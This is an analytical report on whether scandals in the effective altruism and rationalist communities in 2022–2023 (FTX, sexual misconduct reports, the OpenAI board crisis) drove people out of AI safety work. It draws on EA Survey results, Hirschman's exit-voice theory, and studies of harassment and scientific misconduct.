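# Scandals in the communities around AI safety, and whether they drove people out of the field

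## The communities, the scandals and what counts as leaving

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many people in the field came to it through two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community. Between November 2022 and November 2023, those communities had a series of scandals: the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published accounts of sexual misconduct, and a failed attempt by the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to remove the company's chief executive. Some people cut ties with the communities afterwards. It is harder to find out whether they also stopped working on AI safety.

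### Two overlapping communities

EA is a loosely organised movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how people can do the most good with their money and time. The news agency AFP traced its ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer in an explainer that The Standard of Hong Kong carried in October 2026. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in distant countries. In 2007 two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, started GiveWell to measure what charities achieve. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give away at least a tenth of their income.

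The main causes of effective altruism (EA) today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes risk from AI. AI became more important to the movement as EA's philosophers took up longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-run future is a leading moral priority.

EA has no membership roll, and anyone can adopt the name. The nearest thing it has to a central body is the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs the main conferences and the online forum and receives reports of misconduct. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. He has an interest in saying so while the movement is under political attack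 over AI. But the point holds, so a count of people who left EA can include many who never worked on AI.

The rationalist community grew out of blogs, above all LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to form true beliefs and act effectively on them, paying close attention to probability and to known biases in human judgement. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the problem. The community is strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses. It overlaps heavily with EA in people and ideas, though some rationalists reject the EA label and some EAs have no interest in LessWrong.

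*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the course of AI safety as a field "heavily influenced" by EA. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* goes further. It argues that the groups interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold it together. If that is right, a person who leaves the community has mostly left the field too. The claim fits the Berkeley non-profits better than university labs or government offices, where someone can do the same research without knowing anybody in EA.

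### What the communities supply

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved in or interested in longtermist work. Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, reported that respondents had first heard of EA or neighbouring ideas at the age of 20 on average. When asked for the few largest influences on their path, they gave roughly 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to individual people they had dealt with, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to groups and discussion platforms. University groups received 65 to 75% of the credit given to local groups of any kind, and four of them (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40 to 55%.

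Open Philanthropy had invited people whom it or its advisers already thought promising, so the figures cover a select group. But personal contact counted for twice as much as reading, which suggests that a soured social scene could seriously damage recruitment. Two years before FTX collapsed, respondents were already reacting badly to rationalist organisations and writings more often than to others, so some of the friction predates the scandals.

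The money is easier to trace. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* put Coefficient's spending on groups "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.) EA-aligned donors also pay for much of the training, including MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. The *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* found that Open Philanthropy gave $299 million between 2021 and 2023 to support the community itself, through things such as events, student outreach, shared offices and career support. The next largest funder, GiveWell, gave $41 million.

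Some of this money goes to people choosing a career. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists $7,486,651 in grants from 2022 to 2025 for individuals moving into work on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours General Support October 2023* records another $4.25 million for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice online and one to one.

TIME described a Victorian house in San Francisco where EAs, AI researchers, rationalist technologists and young founders lived together to save on rent. The house had no formal link to EA, but about a third of its residents were EAs and it regularly hosted EA events. Transformer described funders and researchers who "live and work in the same handful of buildings", mostly in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and who often date each other.

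Hiring runs through the same channels. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, has hired former staff of Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. There are more open routes, at least for strangers who read the EA Forum. *Fill out this census*, a call posted there to everyone interested in working on AI risk, mentions that the results of an earlier, similar survey went to more than 150 organisations and individuals looking for staff or co-founders.

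A researcher deep inside this network who broke with the community could lose her landlord, her funder and most of her professional references at once. This is the best reason to expect scandals in the community to drive people out of the field. But AI companies now do much of the safety research themselves, and university departments have become more receptive to the subject, so someone who no longer wants to be part of EA has other places to do the work.

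### The three shocks

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was EA's best-known donor and said he had gone into finance to make money to give away. His FTX Future Fund had been making grants to AI safety projects, among others. Prosecutors said he had stolen $8 billion from customers to plug losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him in 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 he was sentenced to 25 years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that he lost his appeal on 12 June 2026, in the same week that he applied for a presidential pardon. He has since petitioned the US Supreme Court, arguing that FTX always had the assets to repay its customers and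 that the trial judge wrongly kept the jury from hearing this, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). The appeal judges had already ruled that the fraud was complete once he moved the customers' money, whatever he meant to do later.

In February 2023 TIME reported that seven women connected to EA had described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine had interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Julia Wise of CEA acknowledged reports of harassment, about 20 complaints a year of varying seriousness, but questioned whether the movement itself was to blame. In March the journalist Ellen Huet reported in Bloomberg Businessweek on the rationalist side of the same Bay Area scene. She argued that a movement that prizes extremes can give cover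 to destructive behaviour.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board. Some of those who had removed him had ties to EA, and many commentators blamed the movement for the affair. This was the only one of the shocks to take place inside an AI company, so it could change how people felt about their work on AI as well as about EA.

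### The steps of withdrawal

"Leaving" can mean any of several things, and arguments about the scandals often slide from one to another. It helps to keep five steps apart:

1. Dropping the label: no longer calling oneself an effective altruist or a rationalist.
2. Leaving events and forums: staying away from conferences, local groups, group houses and the websites.
3. Changing employer: moving from an organisation that the community runs or staffs to one outside it.
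4. Refusing community money: turning down grants, or jobs that depend on EA-linked donors.
5. Ending AI safety work.

People disaffiliate from a community, or loosen their ties with it, when they stop using its label, attending its events or accepting its money. They exit the field only when they stop working on AI safety. Someone who changes employer may be disaffiliating, or may have been offered a better salary.

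Existing measures do not always capture these differences. People counted as highly engaged on the scale 80,000 Hours used in its 2022 user survey if they were heavily involved in the EA community, "perhaps helping to lead an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organisation". Someone who moved down that scale the following year might have handed over a student group or quit a research job.

Hanna, an invented researcher, joined an effective altruism (EA) student group at 20 and took advice from 80,000 Hours. By 2022 she was testing language models for dangerous abilities at a non-profit in Berkeley and living in a house full of EAs. After FTX failed, she removed "effective altruist" from her online profiles. After the TIME article, she moved out, skipped the next EA conference and stopped reading the forum. In 2024 she took a post in a university computer science department. A year later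 she turned down Open Philanthropy's offer to pay for a doctoral student and applied for public money instead. She continued testing language models for dangerous abilities throughout.

A survey of effective altruists would probably no longer reach Hanna. Conference attendance has fallen by one and her old employer has a vacancy, but she has not left AI safety. A colleague of hers might instead keep calling himself an effective altruist, go to every conference, and move to pandemic prevention in 2024 because he thinks it needs him more. He would have left the field without disaffiliating, for reasons unrelated to the scandals.

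The boundaries of the field are disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad conception, which covers harmful consequences of AI systems generally, with "The Catastrophic Conception", which is limited wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. A safety researcher who switched to auditing hiring software for racial bias would still be in the field on the broad conception but not on the narrow one. This report uses a definition closer to the narrow one. It counts as AI safety work any paid or sustained unpaid work, technical or in policy, that is intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Community ties play no part in the definition. Under this definition, a safety researcher who transfers to a product team at the same company has left the field.

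### The causal question

A person counts as having left because of the scandals if they were doing AI safety work, stopped, and would have continued had the scandals not happened; stopping after a scandal is not enough by itself. This includes people who were excluded as well as those who chose to leave. For example, someone who reports misconduct and then finds that nobody in the field will hire them counts as having left.

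It is hard to tell whether a scandal caused someone to leave. Some AI safety researchers would have quit in 2023 anyway, because a grant ran out, they were tired or a bank offered three times the pay. A person's own explanation helps but doesn't settle the question, because FTX may have been only the last of five reasons, or it may have been the main reason but too awkward to mention. A scandal can also make someone leave a year earlier than they otherwise would have, which is still a small loss to the field.

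The timing makes it harder to tell whether the scandals drove people out. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX's bankruptcy, and public interest in the dangers of AI rose sharply while the communities were in disgrace. The field could have grown quickly even as the scandals drove some people out, so its overall growth doesn't rule out such departures. A single bitter resignation letter isn't enough to show that many people left for that reason.

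People who never entered the field are a different kind of loss from those who left, and they are harder to study. A lost member had a job, colleagues and perhaps some publications, so a patient researcher could in principle find her and ask why she went. A lost entrant might be a student who read about FTX or the house in San Francisco, decided against the EA reading group and became an actuary, and she appears in no record of the field. Rose acknowledged this gap in the 2020 survey, describing it as "primarily data about success stories" that captured very little about people who had left the path or never started on it. Surveys that reach only those who stayed suffer from survivorship bias, which hides lost entrants even more than lost members.

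The two losses would also show up at different times. A researcher who quit in disgust would have left by 2023 or 2024. A 20-year-old student who was put off by the headlines in 2023 would have been unlikely to hold a research post before 2025 or 2026, and by then far more people were competing for those posts.

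## How scandals make people leave: theory and findings from other fields

A scandal can end someone's work on AI safety in at least four ways. They may lose trust in the people who got them involved, find their ties to those people embarrassing, be harmed directly or shut out of work, or lose their funding. These affect different people, and some can make a person leave the community but keep working in the field.

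### Four routes from scandal to departure

Newcomers to AI safety take a lot on trust, including that advanced AI could be catastrophic or that a certain line of research is worth five years of their lives. If the people they relied on turn out to have badly misjudged a donor, that is some reason to doubt those people's other judgements. This matters less to a researcher who has worked through the arguments herself, because she can lose trust in the leaders and still accept the conclusion. Lost trust should therefore mostly make people leave the community, and make them leave the field only if their belief in the danger depended on trusting someone else. This is more likely to be true of students and recent recruits than of senior researchers. The first sign would be a fall in satisfaction and trust among effective altruists, which surveys can detect long before anyone resigns.

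Stigma by association is the loss of standing that innocent people suffer because of their links to a wrongdoer. It can lead people to leave even if their own views have not changed, because others now think less of them. It should matter most to people who have to impress outsiders, such as a policy adviser who meets legislators or an academic seeking tenure. The easiest response is to stop using the community's label. Changing employer is harder, and leaving AI safety altogether would be an odd response unless outsiders had come to see the whole field as tainted. In that case the stigma would also deter people who had not yet joined.

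Direct harm and exclusion affect far fewer people, but much more severely. Someone who has been harassed has good reason to avoid particular people. If those people are her manager, her housemate and a reviewer of her next grant application, she may have to leave the field to avoid them. People who are excluded have even less choice. Some women, for example, say they lost work after reporting misconduct. If scandals drive people out in this way, we would expect departures mainly among women and junior people, and mainly in the Bay Area.

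Losing funding can make people leave regardless of what they think of the community. A researcher whose funder has gone bankrupt may admire EA as much as ever and still take a job at a bank. Such departures should come when grants run out, among people without savings or a second funder, and these people would report no loss of affection for the community if surveyed. The routes can also combine, as when a donor withdraws to protect its reputation and the researcher it was paying leaves because she can't cover her rent.

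### Hirschman's theory, and a community that also controls jobs

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for how people respond when an organisation gets worse. Its members or customers can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). Easy exit can weaken voice. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about education are often the first to pay for a private one, so the school loses the people most likely to force it to improve. But a complaint is easy to ignore if nobody believes the complainer would ever leave. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that keeps members from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work.

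The political theorist Brian Barry criticized the book's internal logic in detail in *Review Article* (1974). One difficulty is that exit and voice are separate choices. A member can complain and then leave, or do neither. Someone who stays and says nothing may be loyal, frightened or busy.

An ordinary member of EA can leave easily by no longer going to meetings. Someone whose salary comes from an EA-linked donor may have to give up her career to leave. Complaining may be just as risky, since the people she would complain about may sit on the next hiring panel. Her threat to leave also carries little weight with a funder who has many other applicants. Hirschman's theory would then predict that people at the edge of the community leave quietly, people at its centre stay and keep quiet, and public criticism comes mostly from people who already have another job to go to.

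In *An Exploratory Investigation Into Women's Experience of Sexual Harassment in the Workplace*, women described weighing their finances before deciding whether to report harassment, and those who could not afford to lose their jobs often kept quiet. The study is qualitative, so it can't show how common this is.

People who can get a job at a university or an AI company can break with the community more easily, and they have less need to give up safety work when they do. A growing market for safety researchers could therefore lead more people to leave the community but fewer to leave the field.

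Hirschman also noticed that some exits are incomplete. Parents who choose a private school still live among people educated in public schools. Similarly, someone who quits EA in disgust remains exposed to whatever danger AI poses. If she still believes in that danger, she still has a reason to work on it.

### Harassment and changing jobs

The strongest research on actual departures concerns people who were harmed directly. McLaughlin, Uggen and Blackstone (2017), in *The Economic and Career Effects of Sexual Harassment on Working Women*, combined in-depth interviews with data from the Youth Development Study, which surveyed the same people repeatedly as they grew up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sexual harassment helps explain why women get paid less* (2018), they surveyed about 1,000 men and women on whether they had experienced unwanted touching, offensive jokes and similar behaviour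 at work. Among women who reported unwanted touching, or at least two of the non-physical behaviours, 80% left their jobs within two years.

In a policy brief, *Workplace Sexual Harassment*, the same researchers, Blackstone, McLaughlin and Uggen, reported that harassed women were 6.5 times more likely than other women to change jobs within two years, and that very few of them filed lawsuits. In Hirschman's terms, they chose exit over formal voice. Given the 80% figure, a literal reading of "6.5 times" would mean that only about 12% of the other women changed jobs in two years, which seems far too low for people of around 30. The number is probably a ratio of odds, in which case the gap in percentages would be much smaller than "6.5 times" suggests.

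Pacific Standard's *The Economic Price of Sexual Harassment* quoted the researchers' finding that harassment at age 29–30 raised women's financial stress in their early 30s, largely by making them change jobs. Blackstone told the Los Angeles Times that these women tend to end up in lower-paying fields or positions. Her comment doesn't separate women who left their field from those who took a worse job within it, which is the distinction that matters for AI safety.

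A Danish study comes closer to separating them. *The Scarring Effects of Workplace Sexual Harassment* (Chikhale, Duncombe and Larsen, 2025) linked four rounds of a national survey on working conditions, from 2012 to 2018, to government records of each worker's employer and pay. About 3% of the roughly 102,000 responses reported sexual harassment in the previous 12 months. The study compared how earnings changed for private-sector workers who reported harassment and for those who never did. Earnings fell by around 6% after harassment, for men and women alike, and by about twice that for people who changed firm. The losses came from moves to lower-paying firms, not from unemployment or moves to lower-grade occupations.

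So most of these workers seem to have left their employer but stayed in their occupation. Occupations are broad categories, though, and a machine-learning engineer who moved from AI safety to online advertising would probably be counted as staying in the same one, despite having left the field. There is also reason to expect more exit in AI safety than in Denmark's private sector, where a worker who changes firms can usually get away from a colleague who harassed her. A researcher who changes employers in Berkeley may meet the same man at the next workshop, or find that he is advising her new funder.

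Economists can follow Danish workers because the state records who employs them each year. Nobody keeps such a record of who belongs to a movement, and people who stop thinking of themselves as rationalists may not be sure when they stopped.

These studies also concern people who were harassed themselves, while most members of EA only read about the harassment. *Sexual and Bystander Harassment Among Part-Time Employees*, a study of about 300 people, found that those who had experienced more harassment reported more job stress, but it found no detectable link between stress and witnessing the harassment of others. Job stress does not always lead to resignation, and part-time staff are in a very different position from salaried researchers. Still, it would be a mistake to apply the 80% figure to everyone who read the TIME article. If readers left, they more likely did so because they had lost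 trust in the community or feared for their own reputations.

### What misconduct does to colleagues and neighbouring research

In science, citations offer a way to measure that wider damage. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) examined more than 1,100 retractions of journal articles. After a retraction, earlier unretracted articles on closely related topics received 5 to 10% fewer citations relative to carefully selected controls, and the drop lasted. It was larger when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct than when it followed an honest mistake.

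New articles and funding also flowed into the affected areas more slowly, which is the closest parallel here to students who decide against AI safety. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012) offered two explanations in the working-paper version of *Retractions*. Scientists may have stayed away to protect their reputations, or because they had learned that the area's foundations were shaky. The evidence fitted the first explanation, but they could not rule out the second. A student who avoided EA after FTX could have had either reason. If she only feared for her reputation, she might still enter AI safety through a university laboratory, but if she had concluded that effective altruists reason badly, she might also dismiss their warnings about AI.

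Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) found in *The career effects of scandal* that after a journal retracted one of a faculty member's articles, citations to that person's earlier, unretracted articles fell by 10% on average. Eminent scientists lost more than less eminent ones, but only in cases of fraud or misconduct, according to the 2015 working paper. These scientists had their names on the retracted articles, so the result is a poor guide to what happens to bystanders.

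*Guilt by association* (Hussinger and Pellens, 2019) is a better-designed study of bystanders. It started from 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity had found misconduct in biomedical research between 1993 and 2008. Hussinger and Pellens identified 856 scientists who had published with the guilty person in the preceding five years but had no part in the work under investigation. They excluded every paper these scientists had written with that person. They then compared the 856 scientists with 1,149 collaborators of researchers who held similar grants and had no misconduct finding.

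Relative to that group, citations to the innocent collaborators fell by 8–9%. The fall began a year before the official findings came out, which Hussinger and Pellens attribute to rumours during the investigations. Citations fell by 34% for collaborators in the lowest quarter by previous citations, but there was no measurable fall for those in the top quarter. The evidence for an overall fall is weaker than the 8–9% figure suggests, because when Hussinger and Pellens counted citations by the year they arrived, only one of four versions of their model showed a fall. They preferred that version because it best allowed for differences between individual scientists.

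If stigma works the same way in AI safety, junior researchers should have suffered most after FTX and well-known ones hardly at all. The study also found that collaborators lost citations mainly when the guilty scientist was relatively obscure. But a misconduct finding in biomedicine rarely gets much attention outside its specialty, whereas FTX was front-page news around the world, so we can't safely infer that Sam Bankman-Fried's fame protected the people around him.

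A scientist whose citations fall by a tenth still has her job and may not notice the drop. Publication rates are better evidence about departures, and the collaborators kept publishing at about the same rate. The publication count included years in which someone published nothing, so a large wave of departures should have lowered it. The margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 8%, and the data stop three years after each case. Still, the stigma that reduced citations to innocent scientists' work did not visibly drive them out of research.

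Hussinger and Pellens cite research by Pontikes and colleagues (2010) on Hollywood's anti-communist blacklist, which found that actors were significantly less likely to get a film role merely because they were associated with a blacklisted person. Hiring in AI safety is more like casting than like citation, since a few people choose among many candidates and can reject one without giving a reason. But the blacklist was an organised political boycott, and nothing comparable followed FTX's collapse.

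People close to an accused person also have a motive to pull away. *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct* summarises a study of 210 scientists at US research universities who faced public allegations of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. Other researchers cited the accused scientists' earlier work less after the allegations, and those closest to them in the co-author network, particularly men, cut back the most. Close colleagues may have known more about the conduct or had more to fear from the connection. Either way, they distanced themselves from the accused scientist while continuing their own research.

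Whistleblowers may fare worse than bystanders. Lubalin and Matheson (1999) surveyed 68 people who had reported scientific misconduct, and most described harm to their careers, health or personal lives, although the long-term effects were limited. Hussinger and Pellens worry that guilt by association further deters scientists from reporting misconduct, because exposing a collaborator may damage their own reputations.

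Misconduct can also cause innocent people to lose their funding. After two retractions in 2014, the Center for Developmental Biology in Kobe, Japan, lost 40% of its budget, and half of its laboratories closed, merged or moved elsewhere. The scientists in those laboratories had to find a new place to work whatever they thought of the scandal, though those whose laboratories moved could continue their research.

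## What surveys of effective altruists found

The EA Survey, a series of questionnaires run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the closest thing effective altruists have to Denmark's employment records. It began in 2014, according to *Effective Altruism Survey*, the EA Forum's index of posts about it. Anyone who feels loosely connected to EA can fill it in. Among other things, respondents rate their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10 and say how likely they are to still be involved in three years.

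Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists about FTX in December 2022, ran a smaller supplementary survey a year later, and ran the full survey again in December 2024. These surveys mostly leave out rationalists who reject the EA label.

| When people answered | Respondents | How they were reached | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 to 1 January 2023 | 3,567 | Open invitation | 7.16 overall; 6.99 after FTX's collapse began |
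| December 2022 (FTX questions) | 1,312 | Extra section of the main survey, plus a separate link | 0.54 below the level people recalled from early November |
| 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 | 398 | Email to earlier respondents, plus a forum post | 6.77 |
| From 9 December 2024 | 2,078 | Open invitation | 7.11 |

### The weeks after FTX

Rethink Priorities opened the 2022 survey one week before the price of FTX's own token collapsed on 7 November, so it happened to collect ratings from before and after the scandal. In December it added a section on FTX, prepared with CEA, and offered a separate link to people who had already finished the main questionnaire. It published the answers in March 2023 as *FTX Community Response Survey Results*.

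On average, people rated their satisfaction 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November, and the median fell from 8 to 7. Those memories are unreliable, since someone angry about FTX may exaggerate how satisfied they used to be. But the ratings people gave at the time also fell after the news broke. Highly engaged members tend to fill in the survey early, which could produce a decline by itself, so Rethink Priorities analyzed each level of engagement separately and found that satisfaction fell at every level.

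Respondents lost more confidence in EA's institutions than in its ideas. FTX had given 58% of them concerns about EA's central organisations, 55% about the community and its norms, and 48% about the leaders of those organisations. It had given 25% concerns about EA's principles or philosophy, while 66% said it had not. About 31% had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures. Lost trust might drive people out of AI safety mainly when they believe in the danger on someone else's authority. If so, these numbers are fairly reassuring, because most people who doubted the leaders seem to have kept the ideas. However, the question was about EA's principles in general, and someone could accept those while having new doubts about AI risk.

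The same survey also found an early sign of stigma, with 38% agreeing that they were "less likely to associate myself with Effective Altruism publicly" because of FTX. Respondents were predicting their own behavior a few weeks into the crisis, and publicly distancing oneself is only the first and mildest step of withdrawal.

Rethink Priorities described the fall in satisfaction as "significant, but small" and took comfort from the 47% who thought the community had responded well, against 21% who disagreed. When the results came out, one reader expected that a survey taken in March, after TIME had published its article on sexual misconduct, would look significantly worse than one taken in December. Rethink Priorities had permission to contact about 1,600 respondents again and planned to do so within two or three months, but the follow-up did not open until December 2023. As a result, there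 is no survey data from the spring of 2023, when the misconduct reports were fresh and more was known about FTX.

### A year later

The supplementary survey opened less than three weeks after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI. Rethink Priorities emailed earlier respondents who had agreed to follow-ups, and *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss 2023) invited readers of the EA Forum to take part. Respondents recruited by email were happier with EA than the rest, most of whom came from the forum and who complained more often, particularly about FTX and diversity. There were only 398 respondents, so the mix of these two groups could noticeably affect the results.

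Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 among people who answered after FTX's collapse in 2022. The uncertainty range for this 0.22-point difference is about 0.05 to 0.41. Among respondents whom Rethink Priorities could match across both surveys, satisfaction fell more, by 0.41 points, but the range was from almost zero to 0.86.

However, when people were asked to recall how satisfied they had been shortly after FTX's collapse, they gave a lower number than their current one, so by their own account their satisfaction had improved. The matched respondents had given an average of 7.4 in 2022, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. They may have misremembered, in which case their satisfaction had fallen without their noticing. Rethink Priorities thought it more plausible that they were thinking of a later date, when more details had come out and their satisfaction was near its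 lowest. Either way, a recalled rating can be off by half a point, as much as the fall that people reported from memory in December 2022.

Over the previous year, 39% of respondents had become at least slightly less engaged with EA, 29% had become more engaged, and 31% had not changed, a modest net shift away from the community.

The survey also asked about specific changes in behaviour. The numbers of people given here are estimated from its percentages. About 123 of the 398 respondents (31%) had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas and projects, and about 60 (15%) had temporarily stopped promoting EA. About 27 (6.8%) had stopped using EA online spaces, 25 (6.3%) had permanently stopped promoting EA ideas, and 22 (5.5%) had stopped attending EA events. About 17 (4.3%) had stopped working on any EA project, and 10 (2.5%) had stopped donating.

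In reply to readers' questions, the researchers looked at which of these changes tended to occur together. Most of the changes were common only among people whose satisfaction was below the midpoint of the scale, but satisfied and dissatisfied people dropped the name "EA" at similar rates. Those who dropped it were, if anything, somewhat less likely to have made the more drastic changes, though they had often also temporarily stopped promoting EA.

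Dropping the label therefore looks more like a response to stigma by association than a first step toward leaving. People facing such stigma may protect their reputation, or their project's, without changing their minds. The researchers similarly suggested that people "completely on board with EA" might think it unwise to promote the movement while the press was attacking it. Far fewer people stopped attending events or working on projects, at least among those who answered, and those who did were mostly unhappy with EA itself.

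### The reasons people gave

Respondents could also write down reasons for being dissatisfied with EA and sort them into very important, important and slightly important. Of the 398, 304 wrote something, and they were on average 1.15 points less satisfied than those who left the box blank. Rethink Priorities grouped the answers by theme, and one answer could fall under several. The table gives the share who called each reason very important.

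| Reason for dissatisfaction | Share of the 304 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| How EA chooses its causes | 22% | 67 |
| Leadership | 20% | 61 |
| Justice, equity, inclusion and diversity | 19% | 58 |
| Scandals of any kind | 18% | 55 |
| FTX in particular | 13% | 40 |
| The OpenAI board in particular | 4% | 12 |
| Harassment in particular | 3% | 9 |
| Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism | 16% | 49 |

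More people were seriously unhappy about the attention EA gives to AI and related subjects than about FTX. This group largely overlaps with the one that objected to how EA chooses its causes. People who leave EA because they think it spends too much on AI are unlikely to have been AI safety researchers, so the field loses few researchers this way. Any count of people drifting away from EA in 2023 would still include them, and a careless reader could easily blame their departures on the scandals.

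Nine people is a very low figure for harassment, given the attention TIME's article had received ten months earlier, but it may understate the concern. The researchers counted complaints about sexism under diversity, which was the top category, at 38%, once they included less important reasons. They also thought recent events were probably fresher in people's minds, which would favour the OpenAI affair over TIME's article. And people with the most to say about harassment may have said it in a separate survey on sexual harassment and gender-related experiences, which CEA's community health team had requested and which was open at the same time. CEA also ran a Gender Experiences Project in 2023, with about 40 interviews and an analysis of survey data. *EA sexual harassment*, a forum post whose author doubts that EA is unusually bad in this respect, mentions a search that found no published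 results from the project.

FTX may likewise have mattered more than its 13% suggests. Some of the complaints about leadership concerned EA leaders' involvement in controversies or their lack of accountability. Rethink Priorities suggested that much of the community had assumed the central organisations knew what they were doing, until FTX and later revelations damaged faith in the leaders and so made people more receptive to criticisms they had previously dismissed. This is plausible, and it would mean that a scandal can push people out even if they give a different reason. But people had complained about EA's choice of causes, its elitism and its lack of diversity for years before FTX, and the survey cannot show how many of the 2023 complaints the scandal prompted.

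One reader asked why the people who had changed their behaviour were dissatisfied, and whether there was one major factor or several. These people were more likely than others to mention nearly every factor, and neither scandals nor any other single factor stood out.

People also left EA before these scandals. For *Retention in EA* (2021), Ben West spoke with about 20 people who knew the subject well, mostly organisers of groups outside universities. They said that members mainly left because they couldn't find a way to contribute, didn't fit in or fell out with someone, had a child or moved house, or burned out. These causes all still applied in 2023, so a survey taken after a scandal needs a comparison with an ordinary year. The questions about specific changes in behaviour lack that comparison.

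### Did the community recover?

*Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited answers from anyone who broadly identified with EA or took any part in it, "however loosely". CEA funded a $1,000 prize for one randomly chosen respondent to give to charity. In all, 2,078 people responded, about 42% fewer than in 2022.

Respondents' average satisfaction was 7.11, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. The decline since 2020 was too small to distinguish from chance. 85.9% thought they were likely to still be involved in EA in three years, compared with 84.1% in 2022. Another 9.4% put the odds at about even, and 4.7% thought it unlikely.

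Taken at face value, this means the damage was modest and had mostly healed by the end of 2024. But some of the apparent recovery since the supplementary survey may come from a change in recruitment, because that survey recruited through fewer channels. New members also raise the average. People who first got involved in 2024 rated their satisfaction at 7.55, compared with 6.25 for those involved since before 2010. The average can therefore stay about the same even if disappointed long-time members leave and new members replace them.

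Rethink Priorities does not seem to have published results from any survey after the 2024 one. It said then that it planned a small interim survey in 2025 and another full one in 2026, but in February 2026 the newest results on the EA Forum's index still came from the 2024 survey.

### People who worry about AI

The surveys don't identify AI safety workers, so the best available stand-in is respondents who think EA should give AI risk a high priority. In 2024 they were more satisfied with the community than other respondents were, but their intention to stay was about average. Of the other causes the survey asked about, only building the EA movement was as strongly linked to satisfaction.

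The same pattern appeared in December 2022, just after FTX collapsed. People who gave more weight to long-term causes, including AI, were less concerned on every question and less inclined to say they would publicly distance themselves from EA. People who favoured work on global poverty and mental health were more concerned and more inclined to distance themselves.

The people closest to AI safety appear to have been the least affected by the scandals, which is evidence against a large exodus from the field. But the link between prioritizing AI risk and being satisfied with the community may have little to do with scandals. EA had been giving AI more attention for years, and people who disliked that would rate both AI risk and the community low. Some people may also rate everything generously, which would help explain why satisfaction rose with the priority people gave to most causes.

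The results by level of engagement suggest the opposite. People employed in AI safety, especially at organisations funded by EA donors, would mostly count as highly engaged. In the supplementary survey, highly engaged respondents were more likely than others to mention leadership and scandals, and these were the top two complaints in the most engaged group. Rethink Priorities also found that highly engaged people's satisfaction had fallen further since 2022 than that of moderately engaged people, though from a higher starting point. The most engaged were also much more likely to mention funding, which some of them depended on.

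These findings can both be true. A researcher might be angrier about FTX than a casual supporter is, because she knew the people involved, and still stay because her work and friends are there. Hirschman's theory would predict this for people at the centre of a community that also controls jobs. In 2024 highly engaged respondents were again clearly more satisfied than less engaged ones, at 7.33 against 6.83. Their satisfaction may have recovered, or the least satisfied may have stopped being highly engaged.

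### Women and other respondents who are not men

In 2024 men's average satisfaction was 7.24, compared with 6.88 for everyone else. (Rethink Priorities combines women, non-binary people and those who describe their gender in another way, because the last two groups are small.) Respondents who were not men also rated their likelihood of staying slightly lower, at 5.41 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.58 for men.

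Both gaps existed in 2022. The gap in satisfaction was 0.38 points then, so it hardly changed over a period that included the reports of sexual misconduct. If those reports had upset women more than men, the gap should have widened, unless the most upset women had stopped answering the surveys.

There is weak evidence for that possibility. Women were 29.3% of respondents in 2022 and 26.3% in 2024. Responses from women fell by 47%, from 950 to 504, while responses from men fell by 39%. But women had also been 26.5% of respondents in 2020, before any of the scandals, so the 2022 figure may have been unusually high.

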